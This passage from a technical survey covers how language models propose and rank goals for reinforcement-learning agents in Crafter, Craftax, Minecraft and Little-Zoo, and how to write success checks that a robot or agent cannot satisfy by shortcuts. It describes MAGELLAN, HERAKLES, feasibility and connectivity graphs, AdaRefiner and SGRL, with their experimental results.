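Here x is the robot's position along the line from one platform to the other. The function returns true after a proper crossing, but a robot can also satisfy it in two other ways once the plank is in place:

- It drops to the ground and drives under the far platform. Its x position is now beyond the gap, and the function ignores height.
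- It jumps across the gap beside the plank. It has reached the far platform, but it never used the bridge.

OMNI-EPIC's published drawbridge task also ignores height when it checks whether the robot has reached the end platform, although the episode ends if the robot falls. Adding a height requirement to the function above would rule out driving underneath, but not jumping. A jump can end in exactly the same state as a proper crossing, so the program has to track the robot's movement during the crossing to tell them apart.

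```python
def reset_test(self):
    self.crossing = False
    self.success = False
    assert not touching(plank, far_platform)

def after_each_step(self):
    bridge_built = (touching(plank, near_platform)
                    and touching(plank, far_platform))
    on_bridge = bridge_built and resting_on(robot, plank)

    if not on_bridge:
        self.crossing = False
    elif robot.x < gap_start:
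        self.crossing = True
    elif robot.x > gap_end and self.crossing:
        self.success = True

def get_success(self):
    return self.success
```

The robot must now get onto the plank on the near side and stay on it until it has passed the gap. Driving under the plank doesn't count as resting on it, and jumping cancels the crossing because it breaks contact. The check at the start rules out a plank that already spans the gap. If nothing else in the environment can move the plank, the robot must have built the bridge.

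The repair could cause false negatives. If the robot bounces slightly while driving over the plank, it may lose contact for one step and get no credit for a real crossing. The programmer could allow a few steps without contact, but it must be fewer than a jump takes.

A program like this can check positions, contacts, counts and the order of events exactly if the simulator makes them available, but it can't determine whether those are the right things to check. If the model interprets "cross it" as reaching the far platform by any route, it will write a test that accurately checks for the wrong goal. Some goals are hard to reduce to positions, such as Faldor and colleagues' example of arranging boxes to resemble an elephant. For such goals they suggest vision-language models, which judge images as well as text, but in their preliminary tests these were not yet accurate enough. For goals that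 code can express, running the test on a recorded success and on each known shortcut would catch mistakes like the one in the cube task before training begins.

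## MAGELLAN: finding out which goals can be learned

Even with a correct success check, an agent can waste most of its training on goals it has no chance of reaching. A language model can produce thousands of goals, and many of them will be impossible or far too hard for an untrained agent. Testing every goal to find out which ones the agent can reach uses up episodes, and the results change as the agent improves. Testing 25,000 goals once, with ten attempts at each, takes 250,000 episodes, which is half of the training run in the main experiment described below.

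### Learning progress

Ideally, an agent would practise the goals on which practice helps most. If Pₜ(g) is the probability that the agent reaches goal g after t episodes of training, the benefit of k more episodes is Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g). Nobody can observe this in advance, so researchers use learning progress, the measure behind OMNI, as a guide. Without OMNI's extra weight on low success rates, the formula is:

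LPₜ(g) = | Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g) |

Suppose an agent in Crafter practises each goal in proportion to its learning progress (the success rates are invented):

| Goal | Success rate earlier | Success rate now | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Collect wood | 98% | 99% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Make a wood pickaxe | 10% | 35% | 0.25 | 61% |
| Place a plant | 80% | 65% | 0.15 | 37% |
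| Collect a diamond | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Drink a tree | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The success rates for collecting wood and drinking a tree barely change, so the agent avoids both without anyone labelling one as easy and the other as impossible. It also returns to placing plants, which it has started to forget how to do.

The idea is older than language models. According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, researchers in the 1990s rewarded agents for getting better at predicting the world. From 2007, some proposed rewarding improvement at reaching goals instead.

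A simpler rule would be to practise goals with middling success rates. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can fail. In Minecraft, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20 percent of episodes, even a perfect agent succeeds only 20 percent of the time. The rule would keep choosing this goal forever, even though learning progress on it falls to zero once the agent has learned it.

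The same team, at OpenAI, trained agents to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. One version counted only improvements as progress. When its agent got better at finding saplings, it practised more on the surface, improved at obtaining other surface items and forgot how to obtain underground ones. It recovered later, but the cycle repeated. The version that also counted declines avoided this.

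### How MAGELLAN predicts progress

A program can regularly retest the agent on every goal when there are about a hundred, or even the roughly 1,100 in Zhang and colleagues' OMNI experiment, but this becomes impractical with tens of thousands. It could instead use the results of ordinary practice, but 500,000 episodes spread evenly over 25,000 goals give only 20 attempts per goal. An expert could sort the goals into groups so that their results can be pooled, but would have to know in advance which goals belong together.

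In *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), the agent's own language model learns to predict whether the agent will succeed. The agent is Flan-T5, a small model with 248 million parameters, which plays a text game and learns from its rewards. A second copy of the model, with its own trainable weights, makes the predictions.

1. The predictor reads the goal and the starting situation and outputs a probability of success, C(g).
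2. The agent attempts a goal, and the program records whether it succeeded.
3. The program trains the predictor on the 5,000 most recent results, giving more weight to the newest.
4. It also keeps earlier versions of the predictor. The estimated learning progress on a goal is the difference between the current prediction and the one from the oldest stored version, |Cₜ(g) − Cₜ₋ₙ(g)|.
5. The program usually picks the next goal in proportion to this estimate. Otherwise it picks one at random, which it does every time at first and 20 percent of the time later on.

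Because one network makes all the predictions, evidence about one goal also changes the predictions for related goals. Once the agent has grown a few tomatoes, the predictor should also give a higher probability of success with carrots, even if the agent has never tried to grow one. The older version of the predictor still gives carrots a low probability, so the increase counts as progress on carrots.

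The predictor has to learn from the agent's results which differences between goals matter, because the language model's original representations of the goals don't capture this well enough. Before training, those representations had no visible structure. When Gaven and colleagues froze them and trained only the small network on top, the agents got no further than growing plants.

### Little-Zoo

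Gaven and colleagues built a text game, Little-Zoo, in which most goals are impossible. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with the objects in the scene. The agent grows a plant by bringing water to a seed, a baby herbivore by bringing it a grown plant, and a baby carnivore by bringing it a grown herbivore. The game determines success exactly, so errors in checking don't distort the success rates.

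| Kind of goal | Share of goals | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Impossible | 80% | – |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 10 |

Some impossible goals are easy to recognise, such as growing a desk or grasping a rabbit when there isn't one. Recognising others requires knowing the whole chain. "Grow coyote" is impossible in a scene with water, a baby coyote, a baby elephant and a baby cow, because there is no plant to feed the herbivores. Under ELLM's categories this would be a context-insensitive goal, but nothing new can enter a Little-Zoo scene, so the agent can't find a plant elsewhere.

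According to the paper's main text, these shares match those in the full set of about 20 million goals. According to its appendix, however, 92 percent of the goals in the full set are impossible, and the team used a lower share because random exploration was otherwise too slow to find learnable goals.

### What the agents learned

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing among 25,000 goals, using eight runs of 500,000 episodes each. One chose goals at random. Another measured learning progress separately for each goal, using only practice results. The third measured it for five groups of goals defined by an expert, one of which held all the impossible goals.

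MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90 percent success on every kind of possible goal. The method with expert groups learned faster because of how it explored at random, although MAGELLAN estimated the agent's abilities about as accurately. MAGELLAN's random picks are drawn from all 25,000 goals, and only one in a thousand is about growing a carnivore. At a 20 percent exploration rate, it explores a carnivore goal in about one episode in 5,000. The other method picks a group at random, so it explores one in about one episode in 25. Much of its advantage therefore came from groups that identified the impossible goals in advance.

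The team also tested the predictions on goals the agents had never practised. MAGELLAN's average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking, which predicts zero success on any new goal. MAGELLAN did worst on carnivores, with an error of 0.30, because it overestimated how well the agent's skills would carry over.

### When the goals change

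A system that keeps generating goals needs to judge new ones quickly. To test how well the four methods do this, Gaven and colleagues paused a MAGELLAN run at ten points, replaced every goal with an unseen one and continued for 50,000 episodes with each method.

The results depended on what the agent was learning at the time. After 150,000 episodes it was making rapid progress on carnivores. MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to earlier ones, and the agent kept practising them and did as well as with the method that used expert groups. Separate tracking had to start again from nothing. At later points, agents that used separate tracking or random choice lost some of their earlier skill and did not regain it within the 50,000 episodes.

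After the first 50,000 episodes, however, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no progress on anything else. MAGELLAN then had nothing to carry over to the new goals and did no better than the simpler methods. Expert groups again helped the agent find something new to learn sooner. The replacement goals all came from the same categories as the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well MAGELLAN would work on a new kind of goal.

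### HERAKLES: turning goals into steps

In *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), MAGELLAN chooses the goals, and the agent learns to treat each mastered goal as a single step towards harder ones, which shortens the path to them. Two policies work together to reach the goals. The high-level policy is Mistral 7B, a language model that reads a description of the game and chooses either a basic action or a skill such as "collect wood". The low-level policy is a set of small, fast neural networks, one per skill, that take the game image as input and choose the basic actions.

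Suppose the goal is to place a table. At first, the language model has to direct the agent almost one action at a time. When the agent succeeds, the program joins the basic actions into one sequence and trains a small network to reproduce it for the goal "place table". The team calls this skill compilation. Once the network is reliable, the language model can choose "place table" as one step towards a wood pickaxe.

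Shorter chains make a first success much more likely. If an agent chooses correctly nine times out of ten and its skills work, it completes a chain of 40 choices in 1.5 percent of attempts and a chain of 4 in 66 percent.

Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES in a version of Crafter without enemies, hunger or thirst. This version has 11 goals, from going to a tree to placing a furnace, and the experimenters wrote a success check for each. After 30,000 high-level choices, HERAKLES agents made a wood pickaxe in 93 percent of attempts. FuN, an older two-level method whose subgoals are lists of numbers instead of phrases, succeeded in 10 percent, and a language model choosing only basic actions almost never did. HERAKLES agents also made a wood sword in 69 percent of attempts, though they had never practised it.

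The comparison with the single language model favors HERAKLES, because one high-level choice can last up to 128 game steps in HERAKLES but only one step when the language model acts alone. The prompt also lists the requirements for each basic action, including the wood and the table needed for a pickaxe. ELLM's Codex had no such list when it failed to suggest the pickaxe.

HERAKLES also decides which skills to offer the language model. A predictor like MAGELLAN's estimates the probability that the low-level policy would succeed at each skill in the current situation. The program offers the skill with that probability, or with a small minimum probability so that new skills get a chance. When Carta and colleagues offered every skill all the time, the agents did better at first, because the language model called unlearned skills that made them wander for long stretches and sometimes reach a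 goal by luck. These agents levelled off at a score of about 65, using Hafner's formula on this smaller set of goals, while the full system passed 80 and was still improving.

This filter relies on the predicted success rate, so a biased predictor affects it more than it affects MAGELLAN. If a prediction is 30 points too high both before and after practice, the error cancels when MAGELLAN subtracts one from the other, but HERAKLES would keep offering a skill that doesn't work. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, give a reason to expect such errors. They trained ten language models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The predictions followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant subjects they followed how consistently the model gave the same answer, so a model that reliably chose a wrong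 answer often predicted that it was right. Quiz questions are very different from playing Crafter, but a predictor might also overestimate a skill that fails in the same way every time.

### Goals the agent has never reached

In the Crafter example above, collecting a diamond and drinking a tree both have zero learning progress. Collecting a diamond is a worthwhile goal that the agent isn't ready for, while drinking a tree is impossible, but the agent has only failed at both. Telling them apart can take many more attempts. An agent that reaches a goal once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 98 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row and a 37 percent chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

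Kanitscheider and colleagues' experiment had the same ambiguity. Their best agent never obtained 27 of the 113 items on their original list. Six of those 27 were impossible to obtain, which the team realised only later. The other 21 were possible, but their learning progress was also zero.

Sharing evidence between goals helps when a related goal has started to improve. In Little-Zoo, the agent moved on to herbivores soon after plants when it used MAGELLAN, while with separate tracking it tended to stay with the kind of goal it had already learned. But failures on one goal also affect the predictions for related goals. "Grow lion" in a scene with everything the agent needs looks much like "grow lion" in a scene without water, and until the agent has grown a carnivore, both always fail. In one variant, where the agent and the predictor shared their trainable weights, the agents never mastered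 carnivores and the predictor grouped those goals with the impossible ones.

The first success therefore has to come from something other than learning progress. MAGELLAN relies on random choice, which is slow when most goals are impossible. Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for obtaining any item on the list that it could not yet obtain reliably, whatever its current goal. With goals chosen at random, the bonus raised the number of items the agent learned to obtain from 17 to about 70. Choosing goals by learning progress then raised it to 82. Most of the gain came from the bonus, though each figure comes from a single run.

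Pappalardo and colleagues tested learning progress on single hard targets in Craftax, with other goals available for practice. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents guided by learning progress alone reached the Dungeon in 2 percent of episodes and never held 64 wood or placed a furnace. Only progress on the target counted, so until the agent first succeeded at it, the method could not rank the practice goals and spread most of the training evenly across them. The team's remedy includes asking a language model in advance which other skills would show that the agent is ready for a goal.

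## Prerequisites and success conditions for 256 Craftax goals

An agent's learning progress is zero on every goal it has never reached, so learning progress gives no basis for choosing which of these goals to practise first. Pappalardo and colleagues tried to base that choice on a language model's knowledge of how skills build on each other. They wrote 256 Craftax goals themselves rather than having the model propose them, and gave each an exact success condition. Before training, they asked the model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, how practice on one goal would help with the others. A fixed list lacks the open-endedness of ELLM's suggestions, but it makes the success check almost entirely reliable, so the results depend mainly on the choice of goals.

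### The goals

| Kind of goal | Number | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Hold an amount of something | 56 | Have at least 64 wood |
| Obtain a tool, weapon or armour | 17 | Obtain a stone pickaxe or better |
| Enchant equipment | 6 | Apply a fire enchantment to a bow |
| Raise an attribute | 12 | Reach strength level 3 |
| Reach a floor | 8 | Reach floor 1, the Dungeon |
| Place or plant something | 3 | Place a furnace |
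| See something | 39 | See a skeleton |
| Stand next to something | 52 | Be adjacent to iron |
| Damage a creature | 19 | Damage a zombie |
| Defeat a creature | 19 | Defeat a zombie |
| Kill several monsters on one floor | 25 | Kill at least 8 hostile monsters in the Dungeon |

Each episode has one goal. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the step where it meets that goal's success condition, and the episode ends. Craftax's own rewards don't count, and neither does reaching any other goal on the list.

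Ending the episode when the agent reaches its goal prevents it from collecting the same reward twice. It also makes simple success conditions reliable. Every episode starts with an empty inventory, so an agent holding a pickaxe must have obtained it after receiving the goal. Matthews and colleagues (2026) instead give the agent a new goal in the same world as soon as it reaches the old one. If the new goal is "stone pickaxe" and the agent already has one, it presumably succeeds at the next step without doing anything.

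### What counts as success

Goals for amounts depend on what the agent holds at one moment, not on the total it has collected over the episode. If an agent with a goal of 64 wood spends two pieces on a table, it has to replace them. The program can check this from the current inventory, while checking a running total would require a record of every earlier gain. Craftax players make arrows two at a time and torches four at a time, so the lowest goals for these items are 2 and 4.

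Matthews and colleagues' 2026 benchmark requires exact amounts for small quantities, so an agent can't satisfy "4 wood" and "5 wood" at once. They argue that goals which exclude each other encourage exploration. Exact amounts can also make a goal much harder to reach, most clearly with arrows. After a billion steps, one of their agents held exactly 2 arrows in 81 percent of attempts and exactly 4 in 69 percent, but exactly 3 in only 1 percent. Crafting takes the agent straight from 2 to 4. To have 3, it must fire one, which requires a bow, or find an odd number in a chest. If the condition were "at least 3", an agent with 4 arrows would pass.

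The words "or better" solve a similar problem with tools. Craftax records only the best pickaxe a player has obtained, and chests sometimes contain tools. If an agent finds an iron pickaxe before making a wood one, the game will not register a wood pickaxe for the rest of the episode, so a condition that required exactly a wood pickaxe would be impossible to meet. With "or better", the check measures whether the agent has a good enough tool, but not whether it knows how to make one.

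To see an object, the agent must be in a position where the object is lit and within the 9-by-11 area around the agent, so a diamond in a dark part of a cave doesn't count. To be adjacent to an object, the agent must be directly north, south, east or west of it. Matthews and colleagues have a separate goal for each direction, which is one reason their list has 512 entries. Pappalardo and colleagues accept any of the four, since a person who asks an agent to stand next to a tree rarely cares which side.

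Damaging a creature and defeating it are separate goals, so, unlike in ELLM, a single blow can't earn the reward for a kill. The goals for killing several monsters on a floor go up to eight kills because the ladder down from most of the lower floors unlocks only after the player defeats eight hostile creatures there.

Pappalardo and colleagues report one fault in their checks. The program sometimes fails to detect when an arrow or spell kills a cow, bat or snail, so the agent has to attack another one. These false negatives affect only six of the 256 goals. They could make the agent favour direct attacks on those animals, but they can't lead to a reward for something it didn't do.

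A language model can also write such conditions. In *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, DeepSeek-V3 uses Hafner's paper and part of Crafter's code to list each subgoal's preconditions and expected effects. A program compares descriptions of two successive steps and rewards the agent if the changes between them match the expected effects. This avoids ELLM's mistake of rewarding attempts, but the program also marks a zombie as having disappeared when it walks out of view, so disappearance is a poor sign of a kill.

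The same system rewards each subgoal only once per plan. After a million steps, its agents had a Crafter score of 17.6 percent. When the researchers rewarded every repetition, the score fell to 15.5 percent, slightly below the 16.1 percent that agents reached with no subgoal rewards. These differences are not much larger than the spread between runs, but they fit what Du and colleagues found when they removed ELLM's once-per-episode rule.

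### Prerequisites in the game and transfer in learning

An agent that gathers two pieces of wood can then place a table, but when the episode ends, the wood is gone and only the changes to the agent's policy remain. To choose what the agent should practise, we therefore need to know what it learns from one goal that will help with another, which researchers call transfer.

The game's prerequisites are evidence of transfer between goals, but they don't determine it. Learning to fight zombies will probably help an agent fight skeletons, although the game requires neither before the other. Practice on a harder goal can also help with an easier one. An agent that has learned to make an iron pickaxe has learned most of what it needs to make a stone one. Pappalardo and colleagues include both points in their prompt to the model.

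Transfer also depends on the learner. The researchers trained two kinds of agent, described below, and had Gemini judge the goals separately for each, changing only the description of the learner.

Treating the game's prerequisites as a strict order for practice can prevent an agent from directly practicing many achievements. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model with 14 billion parameters writes practice levels for Craftax. One version allowed levels for an achievement only after the agent had reached a 30 percent success rate on each of its prerequisites. In the first runs, agents never got above 20 percent on entering the Gnomish Mines, the second floor down, so 27 of the 67 achievements remained unavailable for direct practice, including defeating the creatures that live there.

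Late in training, agents under this rule and several related restrictions defeated a gnome warrior in 1.6 percent of episodes, compared with 15.1 percent for agents without the restrictions. Total reward, the usual measure of performance, was about the same for both groups and so did not show the drop.

The team then changed three of the graph's 94 links, so that practice against three creatures from the Mines required only entry to the Dungeon. All three runs recovered the lost skills, though this version also differed in another setting. All three runs with a randomly rewired graph recovered them too, presumably because the errors happened to allow the right practice. The skills also returned when the team kept the original graph but removed a rule against starting practice on deep floors. A correct list of prerequisites can therefore hinder an agent's learning if the program uses it to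 forbid practice.

### When a goal is ready for practice

Pappalardo and colleagues use readiness to adjust how often the agent practises a goal, without forbidding any. For each goal, Gemini first judges whether an untrained agent would reach it often enough by chance to start learning. If not, the model names one to three other goals on which the agent should be competent first. The researchers repeat this five times with the goals in different orders. They call the result a feasibility-evidence graph, and it gives each goal m a readiness value:

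f(m) = E(⊥, m) + Σₛ E(s, m) P(s)

P(s) is the agent's current success rate on goal s, and E(s, m) is the weight of s as evidence that the agent is ready for m. E(⊥, m) is the share of the five judgements that the agent could learn m from scratch. Each judgement has a weight of one fifth, split equally among the goals it names.

Take the goal of holding 64 wood. Suppose that four judgements name "have at least 32 wood" alone, while the fifth names it together with the stone pickaxe (these are invented judgements). The weight for 32 wood is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, and the weight for the pickaxe is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. If the agent succeeds at 32 wood in 60 percent of episodes and at the pickaxe in 20 percent, readiness is

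0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56.

As the agent gets better at holding 32 wood, the program chooses the 64-wood goal more often, even though the agent has never reached it.

An average can overstate an agent's readiness for a goal that requires several skills together. Suppose all five judgements list "have at least 1 iron" and "place a furnace" as evidence for an iron pickaxe. An agent that always places furnaces but never finds iron would have a readiness of 0.5, though it can't make the pickaxe. The Crafter graph in *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning* distinguishes goals that need every prerequisite, such as wood and a table for a wood sword, from goals that need only one of several, such as a wood or stone sword for defeating a zombie. The zombie example also shows how easily a model can list useful advice as a requirement, since a player can defeat a zombie with bare hands.

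The loose average probably does little harm in Pappalardo and colleagues' method. It controls only a tenth of the agent's practice, and it applies only to goals with a success rate of 5 percent or less.

### What a goal is worth as preparation

The other graph, called the learning-connectivity graph, records which goals help the agent learn which others. Gemini evaluates all 65,280 ordered pairs of goals, again five times. It links goal s to goal t if practice on s should improve the agent's performance on t or make later practice on t more productive. The weight of a link, C(s, t), is the share of the five rounds in which Gemini included it.

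The program uses these links to calculate a goal's downstream potential, its value as preparation for other goals:

D(m) = Σₜ w(t) × max over paths from m to t of [0.3^(number of links) × product of the link weights]

Here w(t) is the importance of goal t. The program finds the strongest path from m to each other goal, using one or two links, and adds up the results. Each link multiplies the value by 0.3, so indirect help counts for much less. The program ignores links to goals that the agent already reaches 90 percent of the time.

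Suppose 64 wood has an importance of 1 and every other goal has an importance of 0. If Gemini linked 16 wood directly to 64 wood in four rounds out of five, the direct path has a value of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it also linked 16 to 32 and 32 to 64 in all five rounds, the indirect path has a value of 0.3² × 1 × 1 = 0.09. The potential of 16 wood is the larger of the two values, 0.24. With these settings, an indirect path can have a higher value than a direct link only if Gemini included the direct link in just one of the five rounds.

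The program multiplies the square root of a goal's absolute learning progress by the sum of its importance and its downstream potential, after putting the two on a similar scale. A goal therefore scores well only if the agent's performance on it is changing and the goal is important or helps with another goal that is. In the wood example, an agent that is improving at collecting 8 wood will keep practising it. Once the agent succeeds every time, learning progress on that goal falls to zero and practice moves to larger amounts. An agent that is improving at finding cows will not practise that more unless Gemini linked cows to wood.

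The program assigns 80 percent of practice by this score, 10 percent by readiness and 10 percent at random. It chooses 64 goals at a time and runs each in eight copies of the game for 4,096 steps per copy, for a total of about 2.1 million steps. It then updates its estimates and chooses again.

### Four hard targets

In the main experiment, the researchers made one goal the target and used the other 255 only for practice. Every method reserved four of the 64 choices for the target, except the one that trained only on the target. The table shows average success after about 1.5 billion steps, with five runs for each method.

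| Target | Full method | Learning progress alone | Training only on the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reach the Dungeon | 44% | 2% | 0% |
| Have at least 64 wood | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Place a furnace | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Defeat a skeleton | 67% | About the same | 0% |

With the skeleton, the language model's judgements sped up learning, but the final results were similar. The full method reached 50 percent success sooner in all five paired runs.

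Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points for the Dungeon. Average success there was still rising quickly, from 11 percent after two thirds of training to 44 percent at the end, so a longer or shorter experiment could have given a very different figure.

The comparison with learning progress counted only progress on the target, which may seem unfair. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore also gave half of the total importance to the target and shared the rest among the other goals. With this weighting, the agent using learning progress alone learned to defeat skeletons faster than before, though still more slowly than with the full method. It did worse on the Dungeon and still failed completely on wood and the furnace. Following progress on other goals was not enough, because the method had no information about which of them led to the target.

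The choice of targets favours success. The team picked goals that seemed hard but learnable, ran five methods once on each, and kept a target only if at least one method had some success at the end. They included these trial runs in the final results. Two candidates, "see an orc soldier" and "obtain a stone sword or better", failed this test. The sword failure is surprising because an agent that can place a furnace can already get stone, and needs only to bring one stone and one wood back to a table to make the sword. So the high success rate with furnaces doesn't mean the method can handle any goal at a similar depth in the recipes.

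### Which judgements helped

Most of the benefit came from downstream potential. Adding it to learning progress improved results on all four targets, and methods without it had no success on wood or the furnace at the end of training. Adding readiness made agents improve earlier on the Dungeon and the skeleton. In a method that already used downstream potential, adding readiness also led to earlier improvement on wood but later improvement on the furnace. These earlier gains did not consistently lead to higher final success, so the evidence that Gemini can judge when an agent is ready for a goal is much weaker than the evidence that it can identify useful practice.

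Indirect links seem to matter for the Dungeon. Agents limited to direct links did better early in training but levelled off at 16 percent. Agents reached 44 percent with the standard paths of up to two links, and 54 percent with paths of up to three. Increasing or reducing the influence of downstream potential lowered the result to about 25 percent. All these figures are imprecise because results varied widely between runs.

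The team also tested a shuffled learning-connectivity graph, which kept the original structure and weights but randomly reassigned the 256 goals to its positions. Gemini's output for a wood goal might now apply to a bat goal. Agents using the shuffled graph kept some of the benefit. In the runs that succeeded with the Dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled graph had by chance given high value to useful preparatory goals, namely approaching the ladder and obtaining a wood pickaxe.

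Pappalardo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method tolerates some errors in the graph. The result also suggests that part of the benefit may come from concentrating practice on fewer goals, whichever they are. Learning progress alone spreads practice thinly over 255 goals. Any graph directs more practice to some of them, and in a few runs those will happen to be useful. The correct graph makes a useful selection much more likely, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of accurate links from the effect of concentrating practice.

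### All 256 goals at once

When all the goals were equally important, the language model's judgements helped much less. They helped agents limited to the game's 43 actions learn somewhat faster at first, but after about three billion steps these agents had an average success rate of about 13 percent, much the same as with learning progress alone. Agents using either method also reached about 94 percent of the goals reached with the other.

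This is what one would expect if learning progress already worked well. With 256 goals that matter, the agent is nearly always improving at some of them, so it doesn't need a language model to find useful practice.

The judgements helped more with the other kind of agent, which can choose goals it has already learned as actions. For example, an agent trying to place a furnace can choose "obtain a wood pickaxe or better". It then pursues that goal for 32 steps, using the same network, before returning to the furnace. A goal becomes available once the agent achieves it at least a third of the time. HERAKLES also reuses learned skills, but it stores them in separate networks.

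With these subroutine calls, average success reached 31.3 percent for the full method and 25.5 percent for learning progress alone. Agents had at least some success on 41.3 percent of the goals with the full method and 31.6 percent with learning progress alone. The full method probably did better because agents can now use a mastered goal directly in other tasks, so it matters more which goals they master first. The calls made a larger difference than the graphs. They roughly doubled average success under learning progress alone, and the language model's judgements added about six points. Even the best agents never reached about 150 of the 256 goals.

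### Other ways to use the same information

Exact conditions also let an agent learn about every goal from every step of play. In their 2026 paper, Matthews and colleagues train a network that estimates the value of each action for all 512 goals at once. At each step, the program checks the new observation against every goal's condition and updates every estimate, whichever goal the agent is pursuing. This slowed training by only 34 percent compared with learning about one goal at a time.

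After a billion steps, Matthews and colleagues' agents obtained a stone sword in 88 percent of attempts and stood next to a furnace in 95 percent, without help from a language model. Some of those attempts may have begun with the sword already in hand, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways. Even so, the results suggest that Pappalardo and colleagues' targets were hard partly because their agents received no reward for reaching other goals along the way. Matthews and colleagues' agents still almost never held 60 or more pieces of wood.

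People can also supply knowledge of prerequisites themselves. Zhu and colleagues used Craftax's recipes, floors and achievements to write rules for choosing practice tasks. Their agents averaged 46.7 points after two billion steps, compared with 41.9 for agents that only played the game. Earlier researchers had reported 45.9 points using practice levels written by an 80-billion-parameter language model, and 48.6 using a 235-billion-parameter model. The rules also let agents start practice from situations that earlier agents had reached, so better knowledge of prerequisites is only one possible reason for the improvement. For a single well-documented game, hand-written rules may do about as well as a language model, though someone would have to write new rules for each new game.

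A language model's judgements take less work, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of goals. With the method's batch sizes, 256 goals require about 480 queries before training and none afterwards. MAGELLAN's main experiment has 25,000 goals, which would give about 625 million pairs to judge in each round.

### Judgements made only once

Gemini makes all its judgements before training. The agent's success rates change how much each link counts, but they never remove a wrong link or add a missing one. The graphs also leave out harmful effects between goals, such as practice on one goal making the agent forget another.

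Errors in a model's list of prerequisites are a concern if nobody corrects them. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which items a player needs to obtain other items in Minecraft. The resulting dependency graph omitted some requirements and included items that don't exist. An agent that never corrected its graph ended up with the right requirements for about 40 percent of 67 items. The result was the same when they told the model about the agent's failures and asked it to fix the graph.

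The researchers' own system, XENON, leaves the corrections to a program. When the agent obtains an item, the program replaces the model's predicted requirements with what the agent used up. If the agent has repeatedly failed to obtain an item by every available type of action, the program discards the predicted requirements and tries those of similarly named items that the agent has already obtained. This raised accuracy to about 60 percent in one version of Minecraft and 90 percent in another, where the agent was better at carrying out instructions. In a simplified text version, accuracy stayed at about 97 percent even when the researchers changed the game's recipes and actions.

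Pappalardo and colleagues gave Gemini a long description of Craftax, including its recipes, tools and creatures, which made its task easier in one respect. Its mistakes are therefore more likely to concern how agents learn than how the game works. Mistakes about learning are also harder to correct from experience. When an agent makes a pickaxe, its inventory shows what the recipe used, but no single event shows that practice on one goal has helped with another. To measure that, the researchers would have to compare agents trained with and without the practice, and they used a language model to avoid those training runs.

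## Planners adapted to the game: SGRL, preference tuning and DLLM

In Pappalardo and colleagues' experiments, only the assigned goal earned a reward, so a badly chosen goal could waste a whole episode. Several other systems keep Crafter's own reward for each new achievement and use a language model's goals mainly to steer the agent. An agent given the goal of collecting a diamond before it has a pickaxe can still earn rewards for drinking water and placing a table. These systems also adapt the goal proposer to the game by giving it recipes, feedback from play or further training.

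### AdaRefiner: a score that earns nothing

In Zhang and Lu's AdaRefiner, a small model (Llama2-7B) advises GPT-4, which sets goals for the agent. AdaRefiner measures how well the agent follows these goals with a "comprehension score", the text similarity between the goals and the agent's recent play. ELLM turns the same kind of similarity into reward, but AdaRefiner gives no reward for following the goals and instead puts the score in the small model's prompt.

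In one published example, the agent's goals were to eat a cow, collect stone and place stone, and its score was only 0.131. The small model classified the agent as being at an early stage and needing more detailed guidance. GPT-4's next suggestions were to find a cow, move to it and eat it. An error in the score can lead to poor advice, but the agent gains nothing by raising the score.

Zhang and Lu also train the small model regularly on its own earlier summaries, each paired with the score that followed. After 5 million steps in Crafter, their agents scored 28.2 percent. This fell to 18.7 percent when they rounded the score paired with each summary to 0 or 1, and to 13.4 percent when they removed it.

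AdaRefiner's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning depends heavily on which PPO agent it is compared with. After a million steps, AdaRefiner scored 15.8 percent, against 4.6 percent for the PPO agent in Zhang and Lu's comparison. But Liu and colleagues list a PPO agent with a deeper image network and no language model at 15.6 percent.

### SGRL: a program that sets the goals

Qi and colleagues reduced the number of language model queries by having the model write a program that sets the goals. In their system, SGRL, DeepSeek-R1 designs the program, writes it in Python and reviews it. The program reads a text description of the current game state and returns three goals with priorities. The policy takes both as extra input. It is trained only on the game's own reward, so reaching a proposed goal earns nothing extra.

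The prompt lists the prerequisites, namely which tool each resource requires and which materials and nearby objects each tool requires. It also lists all 22 achievements and includes a request for a "crafting dependency tree". DeepSeek-R1 therefore doesn't need prior knowledge that mining stone takes a wood pickaxe, as ELLM's Codex did. It only has to turn such facts into rules. If the agent has one piece of wood, no tools and a table beside it, a good program would give "make wood pickaxe" the highest priority.

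Every 2 million steps, the language model reads a record of the agent's progress and revises the priorities. The prompt forbids any other change to the program, so a wrong prerequisite would remain for the whole run.

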